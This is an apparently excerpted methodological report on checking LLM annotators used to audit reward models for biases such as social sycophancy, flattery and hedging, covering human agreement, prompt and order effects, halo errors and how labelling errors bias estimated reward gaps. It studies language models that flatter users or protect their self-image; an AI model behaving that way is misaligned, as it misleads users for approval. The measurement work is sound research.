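Indirect language is one of five behaviours in ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' framework for measuring social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of a user's self-image. To check GPT-4o's labels, they had three people familiar with the project label 750 examples, 150 for each behaviour. The table gives agreement among the three people as Fleiss' kappa, and its last two columns compare GPT-4o's labels with the majority label.

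| Behaviour | What the annotator looks for | Human agreement | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | Reassurance or empathy | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Moral endorsement | Whether the response suggests the user did wrong | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Indirect language | Suggestions in place of firm advice | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Indirect action | Coping advice that leaves the situation unchanged | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
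| Accepting framing | Whether the response leaves the user's premise unchallenged | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

These are good results, but none of the five behaviours is simply praise. "What a thoughtful question!" flatters the user without offering empathy or a moral verdict. Emotional validation is probably the closest match, but Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes labelled advice to "be empathetic" as emotionally validating because of the word "empathetic", even when the response showed no empathy towards the user.

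How the researchers chose the examples also affects what the accuracy figures mean. For each behaviour, they drew equal numbers of responses that GPT-4o had labelled "yes" and "no". Real responses are rarely so balanced; GPT-4o found indirect language in 87% of the language models' responses, for example. Suppose its "yes" and "no" labels were each right 83% of the time. Among 1,000 such responses, GPT-4o would label 870 "yes", about 148 of them wrongly, and 130 "no", about 108 of them correctly. About 256 responses would therefore lack the feature, and GPT-4o would have labelled only 108 of those correctly, a specificity of 42%. The real figure depends on how the errors divided between the two labels, but an accuracy of 83% on a balanced sample doesn't rule out a specificity that low.

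Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, repeated the check on moral endorsement with newer responses. They used the same GPT-4o prompt to label 300 responses that five models gave to short descriptions of everyday conflicts. Three of the five authors also labelled each response. GPT-4o agreed with their majority 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63, close to the original result. The human labellers agreed with each other 75.2% of the time on average.

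The label records whether a response suggests that the user did something wrong, and Jain and colleagues count responses that don't as sycophantic. Responses with opposite labels can differ only slightly. One reply told a user "You weren't wrong for being honest" about a friend's cooking, then added that acknowledging the effort might have mattered more. GPT-4o labelled this as suggesting wrongdoing. Another reply defended a user's wish for quiet after work but granted that the friend had a right to guests, and GPT-4o labelled it as not suggesting wrongdoing.

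*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes closest to measuring flattery itself. In its experiment, people discussed economic choices with a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the chatbot from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering), and separately rated how far the chatbot agreed with the participant. Research assistants also rated a sample of 160 conversations, with two assistants rating each one. For flattery, the correlation between Claude's ratings and an assistant's was 0.453, about twice the 0.223 between two assistants. For agreement with the participant, the correlation was lower between Claude and an assistant (0.301) than between two assistants (0.424), but the difference was not statistically significant.

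A correlation measures how similarly two raters order conversations, not whether one of them gives higher scores throughout, as Claude did. In conversations with the ordinary chatbot, Claude's average flattery rating was 6.3, compared with 5.4 from the assistants. For agreement, the averages were 7.5 and 5.8. If an auditor counted every score above the midpoint of 5 as flattery, Claude's ratings would probably produce a higher prevalence than the assistants'.

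Comparisons between groups can be accurate despite this kind of error. Conlon and Schwardmann also instructed some of the chatbots to be more sycophantic. This raised the assistants' flattery ratings by 0.69 points and Claude's by 0.63, so Claude measured the change well despite scoring too high overall. It did worse on agreement, where the assistants' ratings rose by 1.16 points and Claude's by 0.68.

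Linguists have found it similarly difficult to label praise and criticism in general. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) compared labels from language models and trainee linguists with those of a senior linguist. The labels distinguished expressions of feeling, judgements of people and appreciation of things. Flattery of a user mostly falls under judgements of people, the category on which the trainees did worst. The models were closer to the senior linguist than the trainees were on these categories, but neither group reached more than moderate agreement across all classes.

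### How human disagreement limits the score

When people disagree about whether a response has a feature, no annotator can match all of them. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A language-model judge matched the most common human label much more often when the people were closer to unanimous. On the unanimous items, its yes-or-no verdicts agreed with people at a rate of 0.93, but its graded ratings reached only 0.63.

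It may seem impossible for a model to agree with people more than they agree with each other. Conlon and Schwardmann explain how it can happen. They had Claude and the assistants mark which arguments from a prepared list the chatbot had raised. Claude agreed with an assistant on 79.0% of these yes-or-no labels, while two assistants agreed on 72.9%. If two labellers are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

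ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The second term covers cases where both labellers are wrong, because on a yes-or-no question they then agree. Two assistants who are each right 84% of the time would agree on about 73% of labels. An annotator that is right 93% of the time would agree with either of them on about 79%. Claude's higher agreement is therefore consistent with its being more accurate than a single assistant, who may have been tired or inattentive.

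The comparison changes when the reference is a majority vote, because voting removes some individual errors. In the work by Jain and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time, while people agreed with each other 75.2% of the time. Under the same assumptions, 75.2% agreement implies that each person is right about 85.5% of the time and that a majority of three is right about 94% of the time. A fourth person of equal skill would match that majority about 81.5% of the time, the same rate as GPT-4o.

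The same calculation is less favourable to GPT-4o on indirect language. If "yes" and "no" were about equally common, the human kappa of 0.70 that Cheng and colleagues report corresponds to 85% agreement between two people. A fourth person of the same skill would then match the majority of the other three about 90% of the time, whereas GPT-4o matched it 83% of the time. A fair test would compare the model with single people or compare each person with a majority of the others.

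Random error in the assistants' ratings limits how strongly any measure can correlate with them. If each assistant's rating is the true level plus independent random error with the same variance, even a perfect measure of the true level would correlate with one assistant's ratings at only the square root of the correlation between two assistants. For flattery, that limit is √0.223, or about 0.47, and Claude's correlation of 0.453 is close to it. For agreement with the participant, the limit is √0.424, or about 0.65, and Claude's correlation of 0.301 is less than half of that.

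Both estimates are rough because they rest on only 160 pairs of human ratings. They also assume that the people's errors are unrelated to the model's. If a cheerful tone misleads both the people and the model in the same direction, the model will score well even though its labels are wrong. Two people's flattery ratings correlated at 0.223, so the nine-point scale, as these assistants used it, was probably a poor source of gold labels unless several people rated each conversation.

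### Why each new feature needs its own check

An annotator that passes a check on one set of responses can fail on another, even with the same feature and prompt. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared chatbots on public websites with the same models accessed through APIs. They used GPT-4o and the scoring prompts from ELEPHANT to score responses from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two people then labelled 100 of the responses for three of the behaviours.

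GPT-4o agreed less with each person (kappa 0.19 to 0.34) than the two people agreed with each other (0.36 to 0.62). For each behaviour, the table covers only the 74 to 83 responses that both people labelled the same way, which should be the easier cases. The table's sensitivity and specificity figures follow from the agreement rates and shares of "yes" labels that Klem and Peters report.

| Behaviour | Kappa, Cheng and colleagues | Kappa, Klem and Peters | Sensitivity | Specificity |
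|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 0.69 | 0.35 | 82% | 52% |
| Indirect language | 0.65 | 0.38 | 80% | 71% |
| Accepting framing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 76% | 59% |

GPT-4o found most of the responses with each behaviour but also labelled many others "yes". On framing, the two people agreed that 25 of 83 responses accepted the user's premise. GPT-4o labelled 43 "yes", only 19 of them correctly. A reward comparison based on these labels would therefore have 24 wrongly labelled responses in its "yes" group and 19 correctly labelled ones.

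The newer responses came from different models and answered long posts about personal conflicts, whereas the original check of these three behaviours used open-ended requests for advice. Cheng and colleagues' annotators had also discussed their disagreements after a pilot round, which probably brought their labels closer together. Human agreement on indirect language fell from 0.70 to 0.36, so the feature may have been less clear in the new responses. This explains the framing result less well, because human agreement there was still 0.62. The original framing prompt may have contributed, because it included a warning that advice rarely challenges a premise and an instruction to judge conservatively. That would push doubtful cases towards "accepts the framing", the direction in which GPT-4o erred.

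A newer or larger annotator isn't necessarily better. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on whether reasoning openly mentions a given bias, which is also a presence label. Agreement between two people had a kappa of 0.737, and every model tested exceeded 0.6 against the human consensus. But GPT-4.1-mini and the standard GPT-5.2 both did better than GPT-5.2-pro.

If results vary this much for a fixed feature, a good score on one feature is weak evidence that a model will accurately label a feature that a search has just proposed. Claude rated flattery and agreement in the same conversations, but only one set of ratings came close to its ceiling. Wang and colleagues' search produced features such as affirming that vigilance shows responsible scepticism. This resembles emotional validation, but an annotator that labels expressions of sympathy accurately could still confuse praise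 for vigilance with ordinary advice to be careful.

Checking each feature separately takes a lot of human labelling. Cheng and colleagues calculated that their own validation needed at least 113 examples per behaviour, each labelled by three people, to establish a kappa of about 0.6 with reasonable precision. At that rate, the 17 features left at the end of Wang and colleagues' search would require 1,921 examples and 5,763 human labels. Checking all 320 candidates from one configuration of the search would require more than 36,000 examples, so auditors can realistically validate the annotator only on the features that survive the search.

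## Why the same feature gets different labels

Two labels for one response can differ because an annotator made a mistake, or because the description allows either answer.

### Descriptions with no clear threshold

Annotators can disagree about whether a response "uses hedging" because the phrase has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose a user asks when to visit a museum, and the response is "Weekday mornings are usually quiet. The café may close early in January, so bring a snack." An annotator that counts any wording short of certainty will label this as hedging because of "usually" and "may". One that looks for doubt about the answer itself will not, because the response confidently states that crowds and opening hours vary.

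A rewritten definition can settle the case by defining hedging as doubt about whether the answer is correct, as in "I'm not sure, but", and excluding words that only describe how often something happens. The museum response then gets a "no". An auditor who suspects that the reward model penalises every "may" would instead count those words as hedging, and the response would get a "yes". Either definition works if the rewriter and the annotator both use it. If they don't, the rewriter might add "usually" to a response and the annotator would report that the edit had failed.

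Some descriptions compare the response with a baseline the annotator can't see. For example, the long-bullet feature from Wang and colleagues' search is described as using multi-sentence bullets instead of short, punchy ones. The bullet "Film your morning coffee routine in one take. Add the price of each ingredient as on-screen text." has two sentences, but at 17 words it could also pass as short and punchy. A definition without the comparison could require at least half of the bullets to have two or more sentences and more than 30 words. The coffee bullet wouldn't count under that rule, and code could apply it.

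Other descriptions from the same search are ambiguous in ways that are easier to miss. One feature is to suggest a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. A response that makes no such suggestion to a calm user follows the description, but an annotator looking for the suggestion will answer "no". Another feature is to offer a silent version of each video idea, but the description doesn't specify how to label a response that does so for four ideas out of five.

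Researchers who use language models to score text also define established terms differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) compares the instructions that several teams gave models for scoring fluency on one summarisation benchmark. One team defined fluency by grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, and another gave no definition. A third used the benchmark's own definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The teams all reported their results as fluency scores, though they may not have measured the same thing.

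Thresholds can differ even when the criteria are written out. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of texts that people had already judged. On six of the seven sets that used mostly graded criteria, all three models gave lower marks on average than people did. On essays by English learners, the models matched the human mark exactly 14% to 30% of the time, whereas a single human rater matched the average of the others 51% of the time. The human raters had worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while the models received the researchers' own versions. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unstated rating conventions could produce such a gap. If essay raters customarily overlook small slips, for example, a model given only the written criteria may still deduct marks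 for them.

A better definition helps only if the annotator follows it. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 five descriptions of each criterion, ranging from little more than its name to a detailed definition, and the scores barely changed. Human annotators responded to the extra detail, and their judgments matched the expected results 94.4% of the time when they had the detailed definitions. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 relied mainly on what it had already learned about each term, because definitions mattered more for unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination".

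GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models follow instructions much better. But "hedging" and "flattery" are familiar words too, so an annotator may still apply their usual meanings instead of the definitions it is given. An auditor can test for this by having the annotator label borderline cases, such as the museum response, under two opposite definitions and checking whether the labels switch.

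### Prompts, model versions and repeated runs

Labels can also change when the text and the intended meaning of the question stay the same. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, measured this by repeatedly showing language models the same two business descriptions, A and B, and asking which business was more likely to succeed from an investor's viewpoint. They changed one part of the prompt at a time.

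| Change to the prompt | Difference in how strongly the model favoured one business |
|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Turning verbs into nouns | 17 points |
| Restructuring the clauses | 8 to 28 points, depending on the wording compared |
| Asking which description is better written | 13 points |
| Assigning the role of founder instead of investor | 16 points |
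| Assigning the role of environmental activist instead of founder | 85 points |

The choice of model also mattered. Camuffo and colleagues gave six models the same comparison 20 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B in 85% of its runs, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 chose A in at least 75%. An auditor who switches to a new model version during an audit could therefore mistake a change of annotator for a difference between responses.

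The answer format can also reverse a label. When asked whether A was better than B, GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" if it had to choose between "yes" and "no", but it leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale or when giving a probability. In a separate test, more reasoning raised GPT-5's average score for a similar statement from 55 to 65 out of 100, which would have moved the average from "no" to "yes" if the cut-off were 60.

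These shifts probably overstate the problem for most presence labels. An activist and a founder might reasonably disagree about whether a business will succeed, but the presence of a numbered list is visible in the text. Most of the tests also used a single pair of descriptions, so they can't show how often a typical label would change. The tests are most relevant to features such as flattery, where the annotator has to use judgment.

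Repeating a prompt can also give different answers, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible answers and then picks one. Camuffo and colleagues found that GPT-4o's probability of choosing A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 over 100 identical runs. The range persisted at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to make the model pick its most likely answer every time. They attribute the variation to hardware and rounding effects.

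Even so, the probability of A never fell below 0.5, so always choosing the more likely answer would have given A in all 100 runs. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would have given B in between 8% and 32% of them. Small variations therefore matter most for borderline responses, where they can move the probability across 0.5.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score the same news summaries several times. They found that it agreed with itself less than human experts agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.587 across GPT-4's runs and 0.659 among the experts.

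Taking a majority vote over several runs makes a label more stable but not necessarily more accurate, because the vote favors the model's most likely answer even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of mislabelling a particular plain response as flattery, and its runs are independent. The majority label from five runs will then be wrong about 94% of the time.

### How an overall impression affects one label

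A rater who likes a response may give it credit for properties it doesn't have. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. In an audit, the halo effect could lead an annotator to overlook flattery in an excellent answer or see flattery that isn't there in a poor one.

To test whether language models could distinguish between criteria, Hu and colleagues damaged texts in one way at a time. They made 18 kinds of change to 1,000 texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases. In one original summary, Josh wants a tablet and Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple. One altered version adds spelling mistakes, such as "wantts" and "kno". Another is grammatical but says that Brian called Apple the best brand and warned against Samsung. The table shows how much three of these changes lowered GPT-3.5's average scores on a scale from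 1 to 5.

| Change | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | Consistency with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Contradicting the source lowered the grammar score by nearly 3 points, though it should not affect grammar. Reordering the sentences, which should reduce coherence, had almost no effect. GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Telling the models to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and unreliably. The confusion persisted even when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, which suggests that the models were scoring overall quality by default.

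Reputation can bias a judgment in a similar way. Camuffo and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed one of the businesses. This shifted the model's choice by about 13 points compared with the same sentence about an unknown person.

Labels can also affect each other when one prompt asks for several. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score a summary's coherence and then, in the same output, its consistency with the source. The correlation between the two scores was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. GPT-4 generates each score based partly on the earlier ones, so a high first score tends to raise the next. Camuffo and colleagues found a smaller effect in GPT-5, a newer model. Some of its scores for a business plan changed by up to about 10 points out of 100 when it scored ten criteria together instead of separately.

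Most of these tests asked how good a text was. Asking about the presence of a feature leaves less room for a general impression, and the largest recent test suggests that this helps. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 properties, including hedging, sycophancy and clarity. For each property, a model said which response had more of it. In a separate prompt, it chose the better response overall.

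This design allows a check for the halo effect. If a model's overall preference influences its other labels, two models that prefer different responses should also disagree about which response hedges more. The table shows the agreement between pairs of models on seven of the properties, using the 19 models least affected by response order.

| Property | Agreement across all pairs of responses | Agreement when the two models prefer different responses |
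|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Hedging | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Sycophancy | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 71.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Calibration | 86.8% | 62.6% |

Models agreed on verbosity, hedging and sycophancy almost as often when they preferred different responses as when they preferred the same one. When their preferences differed, they agreed much less often on clarity, accuracy and calibration, which is how well a response's confidence fits the facts. The contrast between hedging and calibration is especially useful for an audit. Models with different preferences still agreed about which response hedged more, but often disagreed about which one's confidence was appropriate.

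The falls in the lower rows could have a cause other than a halo effect. A model that judges response A correct has a good reason to prefer A, so its judgment of correctness may shape its preference instead of the reverse. The high figures also leave out many difficult cases. Cao and colleagues asked each question twice, once with the responses in each order, and counted a comparison only if both models gave consistent answers. For sycophancy, only 5% of comparisons qualified.

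Questions about whether something is present can still be hard to answer correctly. In one of the sets used by Rao and Callison-Burch, the three language models checked whether students' chemistry answers contained specific points. The models agreed with the teaching assistants' labels on only 76% to 79% of these checks.

### Labelling one response or comparing two

A relative description such as "longer bullets" needs a baseline, which a second response can provide. An annotator that sees the coffee bullet beside a five-word alternative can easily tell which is longer. But the two responses will usually differ in other ways, and any of those differences can affect the label.

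In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues measured this distraction using instructions that code could check. They wrote 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules. One prompt asked for a summary of exactly three paragraphs on how to pay taxes, with bullet points in one paragraph and the words "calculate", "file" and "conclusion". GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all the rules, then rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic. Four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families had to judge only how well each version followed the formatting rules.

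Since both versions followed every rule, the correct answer was a tie. When the models scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the two versions received the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When the models compared the versions directly, they chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option. The larger models most often chose the assertive version, while the smaller ones often chose the wordier one.

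An assertive tone also distracted the models from real differences between responses. In another test, one response followed all three rules and the other broke some of them. The two larger models could usually identify the better response, whether they compared the two directly or scored each separately. After GPT-4 made the worse response more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two rules. Separate scoring was about as accurate as before.

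Tripathi and colleagues then used real conversations from a benchmark called MT-Bench. They took the response that a model had ranked lower and added one of the three distracting styles. The model changed its preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, compared with 9% when it scored the responses separately. This is weaker evidence than the formatting test because the conversations have no verified right answer, and a more confident response might be better for some users. Separate scoring can also hide slight differences between responses, since both can get the same score on a seven-point scale.

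Reluctance to declare ties is a serious problem when a feature is rare. If neither response contains flattery, for example, an annotator may still pick the warmer or longer one as more flattering. GPT-4o-mini's labels for excessive length in Findeis and colleagues' search seem to have the same problem.

The models that Cao and colleagues tested are newer and often did decline to name a response, but they disagreed about when to do so. When the researchers counted "no consistent difference" as a third answer, the average kappa between models was only 0.425. The models largely agreed about which response had more of a property when both reported a difference, but not about how large a difference had to be to count. Comparing two responses therefore still requires a threshold, which now applies to the difference between them.

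Comparisons also introduce errors that depend on the order of the responses. Two of the smallest models in Cao and colleagues' test chose the second response about 80% of the time, even after the researchers swapped them. Among the other 19 models, agreement between models that preferred different responses fell from 85.9% to 69.5% when the researchers used only the first of the two readings. A comparison made in only one order is therefore much less dependable than the table of properties might suggest.

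Counterfactual pairs have fewer unrelated differences that could affect the label. For ordinary responses, labeling each one separately is usually safer if the auditor can define the feature without comparing responses. If the feature only makes sense as a comparison, the auditor can ask the model to compare the two responses in both orders and treat conflicting answers as "no clear difference".

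### Random errors and errors that follow a pattern

Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish random error, which makes repeated measurements inconsistent, from systematic error, which shifts them in a particular direction. Variation between identical runs is the closest to random of the errors described here, but it mainly affects borderline responses. If polite responses are more often borderline cases of flattery, they will receive more of the wrong labels.

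The order of two responses causes random error if the auditor shuffles them, but systematic error if the response with the higher reward always comes first. Headings that reveal which response people chose, like those in Bharadwaj and colleagues' prompts, can cause similar systematic error.

A loose definition produces the same mistakes on every run. An annotator that wrongly counts "may" as hedging will give most of its false "yes" labels on topics where outcomes vary, such as medicine, law and travel. Halo errors vary with the overall quality of a response, and distraction errors vary with its tone or length.

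Using several models doesn't necessarily make such mistakes random. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%.

Errors that follow tone are a particular problem in a reward model audit because tone can also affect the reward. Suppose an annotator overlooks a single "I think" in responses that otherwise sound confident. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favoured answers without a hedge, so they may also score these mostly confident responses highly. Missed hedges would then be more common among high-scoring responses, making the error reward-dependent, and a second run would probably miss the same hedges.

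## What labelling errors do to the estimated bias

Labelling errors affect the estimated bias more through their relation to the reward than through their number. Errors unrelated to the reward shrink the group difference by an amount the auditor can calculate. Errors related to the reward can hide a bias, exaggerate it, or create the appearance of one where none exists.

### Errors unrelated to reward

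Let μ₁ be the average reward of responses that contain flattery and μ₀ the average for those that don't, so that the true gap is μ₁ − μ₀. Suppose that, among responses with the same true label, those the annotator gets wrong score the same on average as those it gets right. Write PPV for positive predictive value, the share of "yes" labels that are right, and NPV for negative predictive value, the share of "no" labels that are right. Each group is then a mixture of flattering and plain responses:

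Average of the "yes" group = PPV × μ₁ + (1 − PPV) × μ₀

Average of the "no" group = (1 − NPV) × μ₁ + NPV × μ₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) traces this result to a 1973 paper by Aigner. For the flattery annotator described earlier (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95, prevalence 5%), PPV is 0.486 and NPV is 0.994. These give a factor of 0.48, so a true gap of 1.0 is estimated as 0.48.

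The same annotator does much better or worse on features of other prevalences.

| Prevalence | PPV | NPV | Observed gap when the true gap is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.999 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

PPV is low when a feature is rare. When nearly every response has the feature, NPV is low instead, because missed cases make up a large share of the "no" group.

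For a rare feature, false positives cause most of the shrinkage in the estimated bias, so specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If flattery has a prevalence of 5%, raising an annotator's sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 while its specificity stays at 0.95 would raise the shrinkage factor only from 0.48 to 0.51. Raising the specificity to 0.99 instead, with sensitivity still at 0.90, would raise the factor to 0.82.

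Real annotators can do worse than this example. In Klem and Peters' check on framing, 19 of GPT-4o's 43 "yes" labels and 34 of its 40 "no" labels were right, so the factor is 0.44 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.29. The reward gap estimated from those labels would be less than a third of the true gap, even if the errors were unrelated to reward.

The group difference is an average over requests, so the formula applies to each request separately, with that request's own PPV and NPV. The shrinkage is greatest for requests that rarely produce the feature. If those are also the requests where the reward model's bias towards it is largest, the average will understate the bias by more than the formula gives with the annotator's overall PPV and NPV.

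Labelling errors that multiply the true gap by some factor leave a gap of zero at zero, and they don't change the sign of any other gap as long as the factor is positive. In simulations by Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, fewer labelling errors led to more accurate statistical estimates. They also found that repeatedly revising the labelling guidelines raised models' agreement with human labels by 0.1 to 0.5 in kappa across six tasks.

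### Errors that depend on reward

Suppose the annotator and the prevalence stay the same, but flattery has no effect on the reward. Suppose also that the annotator tends to mistake warmth for flattery, and that the reward model gives warmer responses higher scores. The 47.5 plain responses that the annotator wrongly flags then score higher than average, say by 0.5.

| Response | Label | Expected number | Average reward, relative to the overall average |
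|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Yes | 45 | 0 |
| Plain | Yes | 47.5 | +0.50 |
| Flattering | No | 5 | 0 |
| Plain | No | 902.5 | −0.026 |

The last figure is slightly negative because plain responses as a whole must average zero. The "yes" group averages 47.5 × 0.5 / 92.5, or +0.257, and the "no" group averages −0.026. The auditor sees a gap of 0.28 in favour of flattery, all of it due to warmth. Dividing by 0.48 to undo the expected shrinkage would increase the error, giving 0.59 when the right answer is zero.

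The opposite dependence hides a real bias. If the annotator instead flags stiff, formulaic politeness as flattery, and those false positives score 0.5 below the average for plain responses, the observed gap falls by 0.28. A true gap of 0.59 would appear as zero. A true gap of 0.5, which would otherwise appear as 0.24, would come out at −0.04, as if the reward model slightly penalized flattery.

Missed cases can also distort the estimated bias, and they can inflate it as well as shrink it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are hedged, and the reward model scores hedged responses 1.0 lower on average than unhedged ones. The annotator never flags an unhedged response, but it finds only half of the hedged ones. It catches those that open with "I'm not entirely sure", which score 1.5 lower, and misses those with a single "I think" in an otherwise confident answer, which score only 0.5 lower. Relative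 to the average unhedged response, the "yes" group scores −1.5 and the "no" group about −0.06, so the estimated penalty for hedging is about 1.44, which is 44% larger than the true penalty.

Farahat gives an exact formula that covers all these cases:

observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap + k₁ × (caught − missed) + k₀ × (wrongly flagged − correctly unflagged)

The words in brackets stand for average rewards. "Caught" and "missed" refer to responses with the feature, and the other two terms to responses without it. The weights are

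k₁ = PPV × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − NPV) × sensitivity

k₀ = (1 − PPV) × specificity + NPV × (1 − specificity)

For the flattery annotator, k₁ is 0.05 and k₀ is 0.54, so the rewards of the false positives matter about ten times as much as those of the misses. For the hedging annotator, k₁ is 0.56. If errors are random, misses of a rare feature barely distort the estimate, because they make up very little of the large "no" group. Farahat calculates that at a prevalence of 3%, misses must outnumber false positives by about 33 to 1 to cause half of the distortion. But if the annotator misses half of the cases, and the missed cases differ from the caught ones by half the true gap, in the same direction as in Farahat's data, a ratio of 1.4 to 1 is enough.

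Farahat used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to label 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, then compared the pay of the two groups. Remote jobs paid about 16% more than comparable jobs when classified by the employers' own entries, but only about 9% more when classified by the model's labels. About 95% of the jobs the model labelled as remote were in fact remote, so checking only those labels would have revealed few errors. However, the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught.

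Advertisement length was the cause, because the model found remote jobs when a short advertisement said so at the top but missed them when a long one mentioned it only once. Longer advertisements tended to be for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, the estimated difference rose to about 14%, so roughly two thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed and a third from how many it missed.

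This is one dataset and one small model, but a reward model audit could easily have the same problem. A single flattering phrase is probably easier to miss in a long response than in a short one, and many reward models favour length. The flattering responses mislabelled "no" would then have high rewards, so the auditor would underestimate the bias.

High overall accuracy does not prevent this bias. The annotator that produced a gap of 0.28 where none existed labelled about 95% of responses correctly. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) shows that the bias in an estimate depends on how the errors relate to the outcome, and can be substantial even when accuracy exceeds 90%. It adds that a majority vote among several models may reduce the number of errors but doesn't justify treating the result as error-free. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026),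 which examines studies where the label is the outcome, reports that the size and direction of the bias can also differ between models. Two annotators with the same accuracy could therefore lead an auditor to opposite conclusions about one reward model.

### Why more responses don't help

Labelling more responses, which cheap labels make tempting, can strengthen the apparent evidence for a bias that doesn't exist. Suppose that rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and that flattery has no effect, but that the annotator's errors create the false gap of 0.28. With 1,000 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.71, which includes zero, so a careful auditor would report no clear bias. The interval excludes zero with 10,000 responses (0.15 to 0.42) and narrows further with 100,000 (0.24 to 0.33).

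This happens because a confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which responses the auditor sampled. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) describes such intervals as having "the correct width but incorrect centering". Farahat tested this by drawing 200 new samples from the job advertisements, each as large as the original. The 95% intervals based on the model's labels should have contained the true value in about 190 of the samples, but they contained it in none.

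### Originals that already have the feature

The paired difference avoids reward-dependent labelling errors, because the auditor knows which version is the rewrite without asking the annotator. But the difference shrinks when some originals already have the feature, as in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Let q₁ be the share of rewrites that contain the feature and q₀ the share of originals that do. If the feature adds a fixed amount b to the reward wherever it appears, and the rewriter changes nothing else that affects the reward, the measured effect is

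R(A) = (q₁ − q₀) × b

The factor is 0.67 (0.999 − 0.331) for praising vigilance and 0.48 (0.773 − 0.297) for long bullets. Claude Haiku's measured gain of 1.05 for praising vigilance would correspond to a true effect of 1.57, and its measured gain of 0.27 for long bullets would correspond to a true effect of 0.57.

These corrections depend on accurate presence labels. If the annotator's sensitivity and specificity are the same for originals and rewrites, its errors multiply the difference between the two shares by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Suppose GPT-5-mini never misses the vigilance feature but wrongly marks it as present in a fifth of the responses that lack it. The feature's true presence in the originals would then be about 16%, not 33%, and the true difference between the shares would be 0.84. The true effect would be about 20% larger than the measured one, not 50%.

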